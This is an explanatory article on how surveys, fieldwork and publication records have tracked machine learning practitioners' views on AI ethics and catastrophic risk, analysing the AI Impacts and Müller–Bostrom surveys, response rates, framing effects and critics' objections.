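# How machine learning practitioners' attitudes toward ethics and risk have shifted

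## Who the practitioners are and how their attitudes are measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computer systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its practitioners research, build or deploy such systems. Since the early 2010s, sociologists, political scientists, forecasters and many practitioners themselves have gathered evidence on how practitioners view the ethics and dangers of their work. They have sent out questionnaires, observed meetings, counted papers and recorded who signed which letter.

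In 2009 a 25-member panel of senior AI researchers was sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. By late 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) had asked for means to slow AI development. None of those three companies existed in 2009. The difference may partly reflect a change of mind within the profession, but some of it could come from who was speaking and how their views were gathered.

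### The groups

Academic researchers work at universities and public institutes, publish openly and mostly pick their own topics. Company researchers often publish at the same conferences, but their employers can hold papers back. Engineers assemble the data, write the training code and keep the finished system running. Product managers, designers and other product staff decide what a system is for and when customers get it. Many of them have never written a research paper. Ethics and safety staff study the harm that systems might do and try to prevent it. People move between these jobs, and in a small company one person may hold several.

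Companies usually call their internal ethics, fairness and risk-review work "responsible AI". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use the phrase more broadly, for any effort to develop AI safely, ethically and to society's benefit. Their definition covers two research communities. AI ethics deals with the moral and social effects of AI, such as bias, privacy, labour and accountability. AI safety deals with keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, including systems more capable than today's.

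*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to suspect that its designers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher looks at the historical inequities that the system reproduces. The two communities also quarrel over resources, with critics of AI safety arguing that work on speculative disasters draws money and talent away from people whom AI is already hurting. Critics of AI ethics complain that a demand for "justice" is hard to turn into anything an engineer can build.

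Surveys reach these groups very unevenly because the large ones recruit people who have written papers, which excludes engineers who have never published. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) invited researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and cautioned that this may under-represent industry researchers who work on products. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) recruited more broadly, inviting people who had written preprints (papers posted online before peer review), but 77% of its respondents still worked at universities or research organisations. Headlines about what "AI researchers" think therefore mostly describe academics, and evidence about product staff has to come from interviews and observation.

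### What they worry about

Practitioners who call themselves worried about AI may be worried about different things. Some may mean present harms, such as a hiring tool that marks women down, leaked personal data, or lost jobs. Others may mean misuse, the use of a working system for fraud or a cyberattack. Still others may mean catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass death. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A person's estimate of the probability of such an outcome is informally called p(doom).

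Types of risk overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks by source into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places biological weapons under malicious use, so misuse can be catastrophic. It groups loss of control with everyday unreliability under malfunctions, and counts effects on the labour market as systemic.

The common division into "near-term" and "long-term" issues also causes confusion. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that writers sometimes apply these words to the technology's capabilities and sometimes to its impacts. Writers who confuse the two overlook the long-term effects of systems that already exist. A surveillance network built with today's tools, for instance, could shape a country's politics for decades.

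Questionnaires often mix these concerns. In a 2016 survey, researchers said how much society should prioritise "AI safety", described as research aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving capabilities. The examples included work on long-term existential risks. Zhang and colleagues asked about the priority of AI safety again in 2019, but described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operator intends. Someone who wants dependable software but thinks talk of extinction is silly could readily support AI safety under the 2019 description and hesitate to support it under the 2016 one.

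Letting people answer in their own words avoids that problem, but someone then has to sort the answers, and the choice of categories affects the results. O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for malicious use, "misuse" (incorrect or inappropriate use), bias, privacy, jobs, "alignment and control", "disempowerment" and existential risk. Combining the last three would raise the share of researchers counted as having fears of that general sort, even though their answers would be the same.

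### How to read a survey

A response rate is the share of eligible people in a sample who take part, and it varies with who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it and 4,260 (4.3%) stayed in the analysis. They reported a rate of 7.6%. AI Impacts, the group behind a long-running series of surveys on AI progress, put the same study at 4% in its *FAQ*, compared with 15% for its own survey. The rate for the 2019 survey of conference authors also varies, with its 524 responses given as 17% of 3,030 people contacted in one paper and 20% of 2,652 in another.

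The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), which sets the standard formulas for response rates in the United States, no longer treats a high rate as proof of quality. AAPOR's *Response Rates* (2022) describes comparisons with census data and other benchmarks in which some of the least biased results came from surveys with lower rates. The danger is nonresponse bias, the error that arises when the people who answer differ from those who do not. A survey that 10% of researchers answer can be more accurate than one that 60% answer if the 10% resemble the rest and the 40% who skipped the other survey did so because of their opinions.

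The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, refused to answer Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey asking experts when machines would reach human-level ability. He replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They printed his refusal in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which first appeared in 2016. To find out what others who had not answered thought, they picked 28 at random and urged them by personal email to respond. The three who did all expected such machines earlier than the average of their group, the opposite of what Dreyfus's reply would suggest. But three people are too few to show much about the rest, and those who respond to a personal email may differ from those who ignore it.

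An easier check is to look up public information about the people who did not respond. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, compared respondents to its 2016 survey with 399 researchers who had not replied, and reported only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had somewhat lower citation records. Such checks cannot show whether non-respondents were more or less worried about AI, and Grace and colleagues acknowledged that unmeasured differences could remain.

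A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording, order or format of a question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports one from the 2019 survey. Some respondents gave the probability that human-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The second group's timelines were 57% shorter, although both formats produce points on the same probability curve and should in principle lead to the same forecast.

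Answer options can also influence responses. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recent study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts had to choose among a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for progress up to the end of 2030. One critic objected to this choice of options in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Questions about ethics are also subject to social desirability bias, in which people give the answer they expect others to approve of. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists this among the known weaknesses of surveys. A researcher may well feel some pressure to call fairness very important, regardless of how much attention they give it at work.

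Measuring change over time requires asking the same question at least twice, either of a new sample each time (a repeated cross-section) or of the same people (a panel). Zhang and colleagues did both in 2019, surveying new conference authors and re-contacting all 352 respondents from 2016. The year by which researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance hardly moved between the two cross-sections, from 2058 to 2060, but it moved from 2062 to 2076 in the panel. This is weak evidence that individuals had grown more doubtful while newcomers kept the average steady, because only 49 people's answers could be matched, the panel's shift was not statistically significant, and the new sample was given a slightly easier definition ("almost all" economically relevant tasks instead of every task). Panels also lose people unevenly. In this one, 29% of those who did not reply the second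 time had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who did.

That last detail matters because a group's average can change when people join or leave, even if no individual changes their mind. This is called a composition effect. Suppose that 80 researchers out of 100 put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the other 20 put it at 10%. The average is 3.6%. If the field grows until the two camps are equal in size, the average rises to 6%, though none of the original researchers has changed their estimate. This could easily happen in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents with a first degree from Asia had 49% shorter timelines for human-level machine intelligence than those with one from North America, so if a conference attracts more of them, the average forecast of its attendees will shift. Changing who is invited to take a survey can have the same effect, and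 in 2023 AI Impacts went from inviting researchers from two publication venues to inviting them from six.

### Talk and conduct

A stated attitude is what someone tells a researcher, while a revealed attitude is what their conduct suggests. An engineer who ticks a box saying she would resign over autonomous weapons has stated an attitude, and if she later resigns over them, she has revealed one. Social scientists call the difference between the two the intention-behaviour gap.

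The gap between what people say and what they do can be very large. *Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) recounts an experiment in which the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian described a black ex-offender to employers and asked whether they would hire him. The answers suggested that 61.7% would call such an applicant back, but only 14.7% did so when real applicants turned up. In the 1930s, Richard LaPiere found a gap in the other direction. He visited 251 American hotels, restaurants and campgrounds with a Chinese couple, and only one turned them away. When he later asked the same businesses whether they would take a Chinese guest, all but one of those that answered said no or would not commit themselves.

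Researchers therefore can't correct survey figures for hypocrisy by a standard amount. Jerolmack and Khan use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it, though they grant that talk sometimes predicts conduct well, as with voting. Conduct doesn't reliably show belief either. An engineer may stay in a job that troubles her because of a visa or a mortgage, or because she thinks she can do more good from the inside.

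Surveys show how many practitioners hold a view and how opinions differ by age or between academics and company staff, but they are poor at showing what happens when a deadline arrives. Fieldwork, which involves long interviews and workplace observation, can show this, including who raises an objection in a meeting and whether anybody acts on it. But it covers few people, usually those whose employer let the researcher in.

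Jerolmack and Khan would class interviews, like surveys, as talk, and would trust observation more. Two other sociologists, Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler, reply that talk is itself a kind of action, as Tavory (2020) reports in *Interviews and Inference*. That seems right for offices, where much of the work on ethics consists of persuading colleagues.

Papers and public acts record what practitioners do. Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of the links between co-authors were within one community. Such records avoid the social desirability bias of surveys, but they are incomplete. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, where much new safety research first appears, and a list of co-authors doesn't show why people worked together. Open letters and resignations are more convincing than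 survey answers because the people involved risk or give up something, but they also leave gaps. They come only from people willing to act publicly, and someone who didn't sign a letter may have disagreed, been cautious or never seen it.

### The starting point: the AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members including the chairs, among them Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. After months of email and telephone calls, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term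 AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcomed the association with the earlier meeting but thought the situations very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on a fast-moving technique, whereas AI scientists openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

The panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and of any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested outreach to explain to the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were. Members still saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. Other subgroups discussed nearer-term issues: privacy, malware that learns about its victims, legal liability when an autonomous system does something harmful and unforeseen, and machines that appear to care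 about people while feeling nothing. Horvitz and Selman's interim report describes the general mood of a selected group and gives no vote counts, so it cannot show how many members dissented or what the wider field believed. It does not mention biased algorithms or lost jobs, both standard items in later questionnaires.

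## Repeated surveys on extinction risk and the priority of safety research

Researchers were polled about AI risk well before the AAAI panel. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Michie described the poll in only a few lines, which is too little detail to compare it with later surveys. Any trend line therefore has to start with the questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom, who mention Michie's poll in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, ran in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts has since published three waves of a similar survey, from 2016, 2022 and 2023, as a repeated cross-section that doesn't track the same respondents.

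### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist at some point. They defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom put the question to four very different groups, including one of people interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

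| Group | Answered | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
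| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on this mix of respondents. The AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 answers and were the most worried. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, which probably explains why so many of their members replied. The 55 respondents in the other two groups averaged about 7%. If the Greek researchers had replied at the same rate as the AGI participants, and had given the same answers as the 26 who replied, the overall average would have been about 12%.

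"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" also summarises its results as a chance of about one in three that high-level machine intelligence turns out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That figure adds the 13% average for "on balance bad" to the 18% for existential catastrophe, so more than a third of it is for outcomes milder than existential catastrophe.

### The AI Impacts waves

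Katja Grace and colleagues drew their survey samples from lists of published papers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* covers the first wave, in 2016, when they wrote to 1,634 people with papers at NeurIPS and ICML and 352 answered (21.5%). In the summer of 2022, they contacted a random half of the people who had published at the two conferences in 2021, because another research team was surveying the other half. They received 738 answers from about 4,271 people, which AI Impacts gives as a response rate of 17%.

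The third wave, in October 2023, was much bigger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at the original two venues and four new ones, the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered. A pilot had shown that a $50 reward raised the response rate substantially, so the team offered it to everyone. In October 2025 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version under the same title, adding the 2022 results and comparisons with 2016.

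Grace ran a fourth wave of the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published the results. In answers to critics dated 31 October 2025, the group still described them as "coming soon". The trend data therefore end in October 2023.

All three published waves include the same question on extreme outcomes, which closely follows Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". However, AI Impacts sets a higher bar for HLMI, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom also label the worst outcome differently, as an existential catastrophe, which need not kill anyone.

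In 2022 Grace and colleagues added two questions without the assumption about HLMI, and gave each to a random subset of respondents. In the first, respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was about the same outcome, but caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 they added a third version, which was the first question with a limit of 100 years.

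Every wave has included a question on the priority of safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". In 2023, half of those who got the question saw one extra example of safety research, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. The extra example made no detectable difference (p = 0.56), so AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) pools the two halves. It describes almost all the other questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

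### What moved and what stayed put

The table below lists the survey questions on extreme outcomes and safety research that researchers have answered more than once. A dash means there is no comparable figure. The last column uses standard errors calculated from the published percentages, standard deviations and sample sizes.

| Item | 2012–13 | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
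| Extremely bad long-run outcome, median | – | 5% | 5% | 5% | No change |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, mean | 18% (technical groups 7%) | – | 14% | 9% | Yes, 2022 to 2023 |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome 10% or more | – | – | 48% | 38% | Yes |
| Extremely good long-run outcome, median | – | 20% | 10% | 10% | Medians alone do not settle it |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, median (mean) | – | – | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | No |
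| Loss of control causes extinction or disempowerment, median (mean) | – | – | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | No |
| Safety research should get more priority | – | 49% | 68% | 70% | Yes, 2016 to 2022; no, 2022 to 2023 |

The clearest change is in support for safety research. The share of respondents who wanted it prioritized "more" rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the rise is still about twice the margin of error (roughly nine points either way). The further two-point rise in 2023 could easily be chance. The increase may understate the change in opinion, because the question asks about priority relative to the present. Anyone who wanted a fixed amount of safety research in 2016, and saw the field grow towards it, should have moved from "more" to "about the same", which would have lowered the share answering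 "more".

It is harder to say when support rose. Zhang and colleagues had already found it at about two thirds in 2019, but their survey used the reworded definition of AI safety, which made the idea easier to like.

Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell, but their estimates of extinction risk hardly changed, which looks contradictory. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten points, with a margin of error of four or five, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. Grace and colleagues did not publish a standard deviation for that item, but even if the answers were as widely scattered as on the extinction questions, the drop in the mean would be more than four standard errors. The extinction questions went to only 149 and 162 people in 2022, so a real change of three or four points could have gone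 undetected, although there is no sign of one in either direction.

One reading is that researchers became less extreme rather than less worried, because the mean probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly in 2023. The larger pool of venues is a less likely explanation, because Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample. A less discussed difference between the waves is that only 73% of those who started the 2022 survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. If the people who dropped out in 2022 were less worried about AI than those who finished, the answers to that year's later questions were too high.

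The constant median of 5% is also less informative than it looks, because many people choose round numbers such as exactly 5% or 10% when asked for a probability. In 2022, 48% of respondents answered 10% or more, and another two or three percentage points would have doubled the median to 10%. A year later the share had fallen to 38%, but the median was still 5%.

Comparisons with the earlier survey are weaker still. The difference between 18% in 2012–13 and 9% in 2023 is not good evidence that worry halved, because the most-cited authors of 2013, who are the closest match to people publishing at leading conferences, averaged 8%. That group had only 29 respondents, and they were answering about a less capable kind of machine. In the 2019 survey, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%, which would make the sequence of medians 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%. AI Impacts warns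 that the 2019 team had reworded many questions, so the dip may come from the wording.

The expected date of HLMI, by contrast, moved sharply between 2022 and 2023. The aggregate forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI came forward by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in the same period, and two open letters on AI risk were widely publicised. Researchers' answers to these questions show no accompanying rise in their estimates of disaster, although one might have been expected given the earlier date for HLMI.

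Several other answers barely changed. In all three waves, the median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument for an intelligence explosion, which the AAAI panel had doubted. According to this argument, AI doing nearly all research and development could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Of those asked, 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023 attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

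The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated this problem as more important and harder than respondents in 2016 did. By 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Respondents did not, on the whole, think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

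### What a median of 5% means

A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less. People have misread it as the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, for example, described the 2016 result as 5% of experts predicting an extremely catastrophic outcome.

On the broadest extinction question, the mean is about three times the median because answers can't go below zero but can go far above the median. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as the actual figures for 2023. The real answers were spread about as widely, and a quarter of respondents must have given 19% or more. Both averages are correct, but the mean mostly reflects how high the estimates of the most worried minority are.

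The share of respondents who gave 10% or more in 2023 depended on the wording:

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact of HLMI (one of five outcomes) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
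| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues sometimes describe these as the shares who gave *more than* 10%. That can't be right for the loss-of-control question, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%.

A more serious oddity is that the loss-of-control question drew higher answers than the broader question. If humans lose control of advanced AI and die out, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so answers to the broader question should be at least as high. The gap of about three points between the means is too large to be due to chance. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Asking respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes seems to lower the answers, since it produced a mean of 9%. A researcher's p(doom) therefore depends partly on how the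 question is asked, and differences of a few points between surveys with different questions are weak evidence of a change in opinion.

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Nearly two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

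This mixture may help explain why respondents were split over the speed of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. Of the respondents, 38.4% chose faster progress (22.8% "somewhat" and 15.6% "much" faster), 34.7% chose slower progress (29.9% "somewhat" and 4.8% "much" slower), and 26.9% chose the current speed. The question was new that year, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The assumption that all projects are affected equally matters because a researcher might favour a general slowdown but oppose one that applied only to their own laboratory or country.

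### The people who did not answer

Most of the people whom AI Impacts invited never replied, and simple arithmetic shows how much that could matter. Take 20,000 invitations and 2,778 answers, a rate of 13.9%, and suppose that half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. That makes 1,389 people. If nobody among the 17,222 others would have said 5% or more, the share among all those invited is 1,389 out of 20,000, or about 7%. If every one of them would have, it is 18,611 out of 20,000, or about 93%. In general, when *x* is the share among the people who did not answer,

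share among all invited = 0.139 × 50% + 0.861 × *x*.

The first term, about seven percentage points, comes from the survey. The rest depends on *x*, which nobody observed. If AI Impacts had invited ten times as many people and received ten times as many answers, the range would still run from 7% to 93%.

Narrowing the range requires evidence about the non-respondents, and some exists for those who opened the questionnaire and left. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it answered nothing. Even if all 492 would have put the risk below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more among everyone who opened the questionnaire would fall only from 50% to 42%. Of those who started, 95% finished, and an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts argues that people offended by talk of extinction would have left at the extinction questions, and hardly anybody did.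 That argument is sound for 2023 but weaker for 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents dropped out before the end.

The other 15,000 or so people with working addresses never opened the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave them little reason to decide whether to open it based on their opinions. But it also included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier waves, so a curious recipient could have guessed more. In 2022 Grace had sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. The response rates before reminders were all 8–9%. She does not regard this as a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

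The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from 2023. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and people in Asia 84% as likely. These differences would distort the results only if the under-represented groups also held different views. Industry and academic respondents had the same median on the extinction questions, 5%. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they made up only about one in ten of those invited, so correcting their numbers could shift an overall percentage by only three or four points. Respondents with a first degree from Asia had a higher median, 10%, so their under-representation would make the published figures slightly too low.

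Worried people of every kind may still have been more likely to take part. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" still gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, compared with 9% among those who had thought about it more. Thinking about the risk may raise estimates of it, or people who already fear it may think about it more.

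Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole sample, because almost nobody in the middle group could have given more than 10%. The medians are therefore safer to use.

Some people refuse because of their views. In 2024 AI Impacts offered non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only twelve people used it, and two of them mentioned objections to what such research might lead to. If a tenth of all non-respondents in 2023 stayed away because they thought the risk was tiny, which is a generous assumption, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share of everyone with a working address who put the risk at 5% or more would be about 46% instead of 50%.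 For that share to fall to 25%, fewer than a quarter of non-respondents could put the risk that high, less than half the rate among respondents. The available evidence doesn't point to a gap of that size, though it is indirect and nearly all of it comes from AI Impacts itself.

### The dispute over the questions

Critics have objected to the questions at least as much as to the sample. Several spoke to Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* after the January 2024 preprint led to headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He objected that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher takes for granted.

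The objection applies to the question about five outcomes, which gives someone who thinks HLMI is impossible no way to say so. It does not apply to the extinction questions, which ask about "future AI advances" without assuming HLMI and produced medians as high or higher. However, respondents reached those questions last, after many others about human-level machines, which may have influenced their answers. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents rated everyday risks before the questionnaire mentioned extinction even as an example. In that part, respondents were most concerned about false information (86% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern), manipulation of public opinion (79%), and dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), which suggests that the questionnaire did not make them think only of extinction.

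Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that respondents had to speculate about extinction without being told how it would happen. AI Impacts partly accepts this criticism. The outcome it asks about includes "disempowerment" as well as death, and Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some respondents commented on dangers other than extinction, and she has found informally that AI researchers often express more concern about those. Headlines about AI killing everyone therefore overstate what respondents endorsed, by an unknown amount.

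Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues because even the expanded list of six left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, as she usually does when strangers ask her to do more work, and suspected that junior people, who get fewer emails, were over-represented. The figures for highly cited researchers show that she was right about junior people, but this made little difference to the results. Among respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents and 56% of those with over 10,000 citations. Only respondents with 20 or more years in their field were noticeably less worried, at 48%. AI Impacts has no comparable data for the ethics conferences. Researchers who publish there are probably too few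 to change the overall figures much, but without them the surveys cannot show what specialists in AI ethics think about extinction, or whether their views have changed.

The surveys' funding has also drawn suspicion. It came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and AI Impacts has had support from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has come to treat AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went on paying respondents to reduce bias. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. These replies cannot rule out that the organisers' interests influenced their choice of questions, but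 the questionnaire and anonymised data are public, so critics can check the results.

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, object to asking researchers for predictions at all. They think the AI Impacts format treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They instead asked respondents to name the one thing that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% can reasonably be more worried about disinformation, which is already happening. Researchers answering an open question name what is already on their minds, and they may seldom think about extinction until a survey asks for its probability. The charge of hiding variety is a little unfair to Grace and colleagues, who published the spread of answers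 and stressed how wide it was, but it does fit the newspapers that printed only the median.

The hardest criticism to answer is that the probabilities are guesses. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and pointed out that nobody asked them to justify their numbers. He would rather money went to research that assesses each risk and benefit properly. Grace and colleagues largely agree with him about the quality of the numbers. They cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". In the same project, forecasters with strong track records gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts.

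AI Impacts replies that nobody has yet replicated the finding about rare events, and that a person who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also defends the use of guesses, since governments already act on guesses about AI, usually unstated ones. Even if every number in the surveys is badly calibrated, they refute the earlier claim that nobody working in the field was worried about extinction. For tracking attitudes rather than forecasting disasters, consistent wording matters more than calibration.

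## Surveys on worries, ethical views and regulation

Since 2019, several teams have directly asked practitioners what they want done about AI and which of its problems bothers them most, which can't be learned from their estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. The surveys cover weapons, regulation, training data, trust in governments and companies, and the treatment of AI systems that might have feelings. Most of them ran only once, so each shows opinion at a single date.

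### Weapons, trust and publication in 2019

Zhang and colleagues surveyed conference authors between 16 September and 13 October 2019. The 524 respondents, 91% of them men, each had a one-in-ten chance of receiving a $250 gift card. Each saw only a random selection from the longer lists of questions, so a fraction of respondents rated any one item on those lists.

One list had 13 problems that governments and technology companies might need to manage over the next ten years. Respondents rated the importance of each from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important), and almost every problem scored about 2.5. The top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. Biased hiring and unemployment scored about 0.3 points lower. Competition between the United States and China came last at 1.8, though respondents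 may have thought the danger was real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. The ratings show that few researchers dismissed any of the problems, but they don't show clearly which ones mattered most, because respondents could rate every problem as very important.

Respondents rated on a similar scale how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN scored above 2, meaning "a fair amount of trust". The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than the other companies listed, and Facebook scored lowest of the American ones. Researchers therefore had most confidence in organisations that had little say over how AI developed. Those who worked in the United States trusted the US military much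 less than the American public did. They gave it 0.73, below "not too much trust", while the public had given it 1.56 in a 2018 survey.

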